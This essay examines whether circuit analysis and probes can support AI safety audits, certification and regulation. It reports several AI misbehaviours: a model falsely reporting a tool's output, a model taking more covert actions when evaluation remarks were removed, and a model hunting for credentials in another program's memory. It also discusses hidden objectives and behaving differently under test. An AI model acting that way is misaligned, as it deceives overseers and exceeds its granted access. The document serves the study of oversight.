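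Google DeepMind still calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several", but says that one more researcher would probably achieve more by working on practical problems. Its first premise is a strong argument against trying to list every mechanism in a model, which a proof of absence would need. It is a weak argument against using a graph to explain one incident, because the graph of the 491 answer did not depend on understanding the rest of Opus 4.6.

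The fourth premise is harder for defenders of circuits to answer. Successes that nobody has measured can't justify using circuits in audits, and the successes in system cards are a few selected cases. However, the lack of a blind test is not evidence that graphs would fail one.

Anthropic, which had invested most visibly in circuits, also changed direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In the year before the update, the team moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring misaligned thinking that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

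Reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This makes white-box tools more urgent, especially those that can run on huge numbers of transcripts. That favours probes, which take one multiplication per activation dimension, over attribution graphs, which take thousands of backward passes.

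Another reason is the growing number of incidents that need investigation, including attacks by AI models on real computer systems. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what the model was thinking when it acted, or on which parts of the situation influenced its decision. Text descriptions of activations can help investigators work out what the model was thinking, and changing the prompt can help them find what influenced it. But finding the causes of behaviour was also one of the original reasons for studying circuits.

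### Explaining a behaviour and predicting its return

Defenders of circuits can reply that a list of active concepts does not explain why a model acted as it did, or when it will do so again. The false tool report is the best example from a real audit. Deception features were active and a verbalizer's output described the answer as deceptive, so an auditor with only those tools could have concluded that the model intended to lie. The graph suggested that the model first repeated its own calculation and registered the discrepancy afterwards.

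These explanations predict different failures. If the model repeats its own calculation, it should misreport a tool's output mainly when it can work out the answer in advance. It should be reliable when the tool looks up something it can't guess, such as a random serial number. If the model intends to deceive, it should be most likely to misreport when it has something to gain. Training the model to copy tool outputs accurately might fix the first problem but not the second.

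Steering left a similar question open. When Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Opus 4.6, the model cooperated more with misuse. The model may behave well partly because it thinks it is being tested, which would make it less safe in real use. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attacker. Anthropic could not tell which explanation was right. An auditor would need to understand the mechanism, including how the suspicion arises and what it influences on real requests.

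An auditor can misinterpret even a correctly labelled feature without knowing how it affects behaviour. An early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to finish a coding task, so it searched the computer for them and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at the time. Weakening the feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered it and used ordinary methods. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model treated it as dangerous and refused. In some other cases, a moderate increase in a feature's strength encouraged the misbehaviour and a larger one stopped it.

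Anthropic suggests that the feature makes a forbidden action more prominent and, when strong enough, triggers a "guilt/refusal circuit" that can override the action. If so, an auditor who sees the feature active can't tell from that alone whether the model is about to misbehave or refuse. The researchers inferred the circuit from steering and did not map it. Steering was enough to discover both effects, so mapping the circuit would be worthwhile mainly if it predicted how strong the feature must be for refusal to override the action.

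Auditors can also test many rival explanations without looking inside the model. To test the account of the false tool report, an auditor could give Opus 4.6 a hundred problems it can solve before calling the tool and a hundred it can't, corrupt the tool's answer in each, and count the false reports. This would take a few hundred runs and wouldn't need a dictionary. The graph would still have been useful for choosing what to vary. It doesn't have to be complete or entirely right for that, since the behavioural test would expose a wrong hypothesis.

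A circuit can show which computation produced an output, but not which part of training produced that computation. The answer-thrashing graph showed a memorised 48, but the underlying fault was a wrong training label. Developers who want to keep a problem out of the next model usually need to know its cause in training, and searching the training data has sometimes been an easier way to find it. Lindsey also writes that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Understanding the mechanism might let developers predict where such training will fail to carry over, but neither of the Opus 4.6 graphs was used to test this.

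Circuit analysis is therefore most worth an auditor's time when cheaper tools leave two possible explanations that call for different fixes and that no change to the prompt can distinguish. How often this happens is unknown. The auditing games above scored whether auditors could name a hidden aim. To test the defenders' reply, researchers could give auditors a model with a behaviour whose cause was planted, provide attribution graphs to only half of them, and score how well each half predicts when the behaviour will return.

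## What an audit standard would require of circuit analysis

An auditor who signs off on a safety claim needs more than the interesting circuit that might justify a research paper. The auditor also has to know how often such explanations are wrong, what they leave out and whether another team would agree. The main laws and assurance schemes do not yet set requirements of this kind for circuit analysis, though some provide for the access to model internals that it needs.

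### The argument for mechanistic audits

The case for auditing a model's internals with circuit analysis goes roughly like this:

1. Behavioural tests can miss harmful behaviour that is rare or that the model conceals.
2. The model's internals contain information that would reveal this behaviour.
3. Circuit analysis can extract that information with a known error rate.
4. Auditors can state how much of the model's behaviour the analysis covers.

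Good evidence shows that tests miss things and that a model's internals hold useful information, but this would equally justify using a probe that takes little compute. The case for circuit analysis in particular depends on its error rate and coverage, for which the evidence is much weaker.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it. Models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing remarks about being evaluated raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Tests can therefore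 understate misbehaviour, although showing this required only the model's written reasoning, not circuit analysis.

One objection is that regulators of aircraft and medical devices also rely on tests that give only probabilities. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they will meet. They accept that behavioural tests are enough for many claims about AI, such as that a model has a certain capability or stays within a limit on bias. A sensible standard would therefore require internal evidence only when the claim depends on it.

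Seth and Sankarapu also cite a study in which linear probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive responses while falsely flagging 1% of the others. The activations in that study clearly contained the information needed to detect deception. But activations show only what the model is computing on a given prompt, so they may look normal on any prompt that lacks a hidden trigger. The mechanism behind the triggered behaviour must still be in the weights, but nobody has a reliable way to search a frontier model's weights for a mechanism that isn't running.

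No published audit gives a false-alarm rate or a miss rate for attribution graphs, and peer review is a poor substitute. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

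Seth and Sankarapu raise a related objection to their own proposal. A probe can give the same result every time, and removing a circuit can have the predicted effect, even if neither the probe nor the circuit has captured what makes the model safe. Regulators would then have replaced one kind of weak evidence with another that looks more scientific. Seth and Sankarapu propose requiring several kinds of evidence that agree, which helps only if they fail for different reasons. A probe and a patching experiment based on the same prompts will both miss anything those prompts don't trigger.

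An auditor can report coverage as the share of a defined set of prompts that yielded a satisfactory explanation, but not as a share of the model's behaviours. Sharkey and colleagues list as an open question whether it is possible to verify that specific harmful mechanisms are absent.

The argument therefore supports giving auditors access to activations now and using circuits to investigate particular incidents, where the auditor can test a single explanation directly. It does not yet support certifying that a mechanism is absent.

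### Eight requirements, two of them unmet

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 position paper, proposes eight requirements that cover the whole course of an audit:

- Experts in the field where the model will be used define the safety properties.
- Technical auditors locate the relevant circuits and validate them.
- The auditors translate their explanations into terms those experts understand, and estimate how much the explanations cover.
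- If someone corrects a fault, the auditors verify that the correction lasts and check it for side effects.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a diagnostic model is influenced by a patient's type of insurance. Doctors would first specify which facts should be allowed to affect a diagnosis. Auditors would then look for circuits that carry information about insurance, and test them by intervening on the model. The auditors would have to report the result in medical terms, because a doctor couldn't interpret "feature 81,204 promotes feature 3,377". If the developer retrained the model to remove the influence, the auditors would check that it had not come back through another circuit and that the diagnoses had not become less accurate.

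The paper concludes that current methods fail two of the eight requirements: locating circuits automatically at scale, and translating them faithfully into the field's own concepts with measured coverage.

Automatic localisation does worse on harder tasks, and someone has to choose the task. The hospital could choose one because it knows what it is worried about, but an auditor looking for an unknown problem could not.

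Translation has no accepted test, but auditors could give doctors the translated explanation and ask them to predict which changes to a patient's record would alter the model's diagnosis. If these doctors were right more often than colleagues who had not seen the explanation, the explanation would have conveyed something true about the model. The auditors could then report coverage as the share of randomly chosen records on which the explanation was good enough to use.

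The requirement that corrections last may also be harder to meet than the paper's conclusion suggests. Backup heads can take over a function, and further training can move it to another head, so an auditor would need to repeat the check on every later version.

### Would a second team agree?

Auditors in other fields expect a competent second team to reach the same result. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which helps developers comply with the European Union's AI Act, defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Circuit analysis can easily meet this definition, because two teams that run the same code on the same prompt with the same dictionary should get the same graph, even if the graph is wrong.

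A better test would let the second team choose its own prompts and method. But the standard could not require both teams to find the same components, because several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, and two methods applied to one task can select largely different parts of the model. It would make more sense to compare predictions. Each team would write down its predictions for a set of new interventions before anyone ran them, and the standard would set a minimum score for their accuracy.

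Lan and colleagues suggest some basic checks to make such comparisons more meaningful. Researchers would test an explanation on held-out prompts and random samples, and report the failures. They would also run the same method on a randomised model and confirm that the result gets worse, a check that automatic feature descriptions have sometimes failed. Biology has a precedent in MIAME, a standard for the minimum information that a report on a microarray experiment must contain. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist would not prove an explanation correct, and that nobody should rely on an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it.

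Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot detailed enough for two laboratories to carry out:

1. The developer makes a claim that the verifier can test on its own prompts, for example that the model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with making bioweapons.
2. The developer supplies a probe that recognises such requests, a patching experiment that identifies components needed for the refusal, and evidence that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training.
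3. An independent party sets minimum scores in advance, including an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe.
4. The verifier reproduces the results inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps the weights sealed.
5. Both sides keep to a fixed computing budget, such as one H100 for one day.
6. The verifier publishes the outcome, whatever it is.

The fixed thresholds and compulsory publication would prevent a developer from reporting only its successes. But the claim in the example is about something the model does reliably, so the pilot would not directly test a claim that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu say behavioural tests can't support claims of that kind.

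An AUROC of 0.95 is also less demanding than it sounds. If its scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with this AUROC would catch only half of the harmful requests when set to flag 1% of the harmless ones. A standard should instead limit the share of harmless requests flagged and the share of harmful requests missed.

The computing budget would suit probes better than attribution graphs. An H100 could compute about 720 graphs of 20-token prompts a day for the hypothetical 100-layer model, but one graph of a 1,000-token prompt would take three and a half days. Training the smallest cross-layer transcoder would take an H100 more than 56,000 days. The second team would therefore have to use the developer's dictionary and could not check whether another dictionary would have given a different circuit.

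### False alarms and misses

A standard would also need to state how often the method raises false alarms and how often it misses real problems. Auditing games can measure misses. If auditors find all 30 planted mechanisms, they can be 95% confident that their miss rate on mechanisms of that kind is below about 10%. Planted mechanisms may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training, so the real miss rate could be higher.

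False alarms matter most when the problem is rare. Suppose that one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, and that a probe catches 97% of deceptive transcripts and falsely flags 1% of the others. In a million transcripts, it would flag 97 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. At $300 per attribution graph, reading one for every flag would cost about $3 million. The auditor would first need cheaper checks to shorten the list.

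### Independence and access to weights

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. At higher levels of assurance, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. Auditors would also choose their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the ones the company picked.

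Circuit analysis also makes it harder for an auditor to be independent. An auditor with no financial ties to the developer may still depend on the developer's dictionary, feature labels and perhaps AI model to read the graphs, and a fault in any of these would affect the audit. At a minimum, the auditor should measure the dictionary's errors on prompts the developer has not seen, and have people or another company's model check a sample of the labels. Because a developer or a model could learn to pass any fixed test, auditors would also have to vary their methods and keep some test cases secret.

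Access to the weights would let an auditor collect activations, run patches and train new dictionaries. An interface for reading activations and gradients and changing activations would be enough for most experiments, but the auditor would have to trust that the developer had connected it to the right model. Apollo Research proposes that external evaluators receive access equivalent to what a developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it would benefit from this rule, but without something like it, outsiders could not check the internal results in a system card.

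Secure enclaves could let auditors experiment on a model without being able to copy it. Brundage and colleagues report a test of this approach with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Seth and Sankarapu think enclaves can already handle probes and limited patching on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They consider full patching of models with more than 405 billion parameters impractical for now.

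### How many graphs must an auditor read?

Suppose an auditor draws $n$ prompts at random, reads a graph for each and finds nothing wrong. If the true rate of bad cases is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show that bad cases occur on fewer than 1 in 10,000 prompts, the auditor would therefore need 30,000 clean readings. At three hours per reading, the work would take one person about 51 years and cost 9 million dollars at 100 dollars an hour. Even that bound might not be reassuring, because a model that answers 100 million prompts a day could stay within it and still produce nearly 10,000 bad cases daily.

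Existing audit budgets would buy much weaker bounds. The EU's code suggests that 20 business days is long enough for most evaluations. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a basic audit would cost 300,000 to 600,000 dollars and a more thorough one 1 million dollars or more. If the auditor spent all this time or money on reading graphs, with no bad case found, the results would be:

| Time or budget | Graphs read | 95% upper bound on the rate of bad cases |
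|---|---|---|
| One person for 20 business days | 53 | 5.5% |
| 300,000 dollars | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 million dollars | 3,333 | 0.09% |
| 9 million dollars | 30,000 | 0.01% |

These bounds hold only if the auditor can read every graph and recognises every bad case. An auditor who recognised only half the bad cases would need twice as many readings for the same bound.

Prompts with unreadable graphs weaken the bound far more. If $r$ is the share of prompts with a readable graph, the overall rate of bad cases is

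$$p = r\,p_{\text{readable}} + (1-r)\,p_{\text{unreadable}}$$

and the readings provide evidence only about $p_{\text{readable}}$. In Lindsey and colleagues' work on Haiku, $r$ was about a quarter. To get 30,000 readable graphs, the auditor would have to try about 120,000 prompts. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the labour would cost 36 million dollars.

The extra money would still provide no information about the other three quarters of the prompts, whose graphs are unreadable. An auditor can't assume that these prompts resemble the readable ones. If bad cases were ten times as common among them, the overall rate could be about 1 in 1,300 instead of 1 in 10,000. In principle, it could be as high as 75%. An auditor could guarantee a rate below 1 in 10,000 from graphs alone only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 prompts were unreadable.

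The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the sample. An auditor who sampled ordinary conversations would need a separate sample for attack prompts and another for long agent sessions.

A random sample of graphs is rarely the best way to look for a rare problem. If the problem shows in the model's answers, software can check 30,000 answers for very little money. If the problem is a mechanism that activates only when triggered, it may be missing from all 30,000 graphs, because an attribution graph leaves out inactive features. Reading random graphs would help mainly with a mechanism that is often active but does not show in the answers.

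In that case the auditor would need far fewer graphs. If a hidden aim were active on 10% of prompts, 30 readable graphs would have a 96% chance of including at least one where it was active. Reading them would cost $9,000, or about $36,000 if only a quarter of the attempts succeeded. The auditor would still have to recognise the aim in the graph, and nobody has measured how often auditors would.

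AI agents could also make the reading much cheaper. At 3 dollars a graph, 30,000 readings would cost 90,000 dollars. But someone would have to measure how often the agent missed a bad case, and rechecking ordinary graphs wouldn't measure that. If bad cases occur once in 10,000 prompts, a person who rechecked 300 of the agent's readings would have a 97% chance of seeing no bad case. Measuring the miss rate would require graphs from models with planted mechanisms.

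### What current rules require

Laws and assurance schemes have moved further on access than on methods:

| Rule or scheme | Status | Access to internals | Is circuit analysis required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | voluntary | activations and gradients, "as appropriate" | no |
| EU regulation on model evaluations | binding since August 2026 | the European Commission can demand weights and internal access | no |
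| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | annual audits from January 2028 | whatever the audit reasonably requires | no |
| California audit laws | audits optional | depends on the audit | no |
| AI Assurance Levels | proposal | full access from level 3 | interpretability research from level 3 |

A developer can follow the EU's code or show in another way that it complies with the AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Developers that sign the code agree to give evaluators adequate access, time and computing power. They also agree to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Evaluations must be reproducible and must predict behaviour outside the test, but the code does not specify which methods to use.

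The code's rules on serious incidents are closer to what circuit analysis does best. A signatory must report the root causes of an incident, including the factors that contributed to the model's harmful output, and submit its final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A circuit could help explain why the model produced that output, but a developer could probably satisfy the rule without one by describing the inputs, outputs and failed safeguards.

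The European Commission has much stronger powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request a model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. That appears to cover everything needed for activation patching. The Commission can also ask for any level of access that the developer's own employees have, which might include the developer's dictionaries. It can require the developer to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months.

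The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In May, Seth and Sankarapu had judged that independent verifiers lacked the access that the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models assumed. The regulation gives much of the missing access to the Commission and its experts, but not to evaluators who rely on voluntary agreements. It also doesn't specify how accurate an explanation of a model's internals has to be.

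Illinois is the first US state to require third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. California and New York require safety frameworks and incident reports but not independent audits. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Illinois law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and auditors will assess compliance with the law and the company's internal controls.

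Auditors in Illinois must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, and a developer cannot make their pay depend on the result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Whether those materials include model weights probably depends on what the developer has promised in the safety framework that the law requires it to publish and follow. If the framework included circuit analysis, the auditor would have a reason to check that the developer had done it. Otherwise, the auditor could find the developer compliant without examining any activations.

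California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors but don't require audits. Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register from 2029, though an executive order has brought some deadlines forward by about a year. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* adds that the order raises the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies. The verifiers could then have better access to a model's internals, but they would still need a standard for judging what they found.

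Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at AVERI, which promotes independent AI audits, proposed the AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, auditors test one system over a few weeks through an interface that gives little information about its internals. At level 2, they have months and partial access to internals, which they can use to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming. Level 3 adds full access and "comprehensive interpretability research" over several years, and could cost several million dollars a year. Level 4 would be strict enough to verify compliance with an international treaty.

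Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 if major investment began soon. Even then, an auditor could satisfy "comprehensive interpretability research" with anything from a set of probes to thousands of graphs, because the proposal sets no minimum for coverage or accuracy.

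### Circuits in a safety case

A developer could also use circuit analysis in a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The argument divides an overall claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that someone can check. For example, a developer might claim that a model no longer misreports the output of its tools. It could support this with behavioural tests on new problems, a circuit that explains the original fault, and an experiment showing that the retrained model no longer uses that circuit.

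Setting out the argument this way would show how much it depends on the circuit. If the behavioural tests were strong enough on their own, an error in the circuit would matter little. If the circuit were the only evidence that the fault would not return in untested situations, the auditor would have to examine the circuit much more closely. Auditors would verify most or all of a company's safety case at level 2, and would directly verify every part that matters at level 3.

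Lan and colleagues propose keeping a record of the experiments and assumptions behind each claim. If researchers later found that a dictionary had missed an important group of features, the auditor could identify every conclusion that relied on that dictionary. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. For a circuit, those assumptions would include the model version, the dictionary and the kind of prompts the auditor studied, so a finding might last only until the next round of training.

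Safety cases can also reduce what circuit analysis has to prove. A developer that cannot show its model has no deceptive mechanism may still be able to show that deception would do little damage in a particular use, because the model lacks certain permissions or people check its work. This argument holds only while those safeguards work, so an auditor would have to test them as carefully as the model. Seth and Sankarapu argue that control protocols, which aim to limit the harm a model can do whether or not it is misaligned, do not address the requirements some laws place on the model itself.
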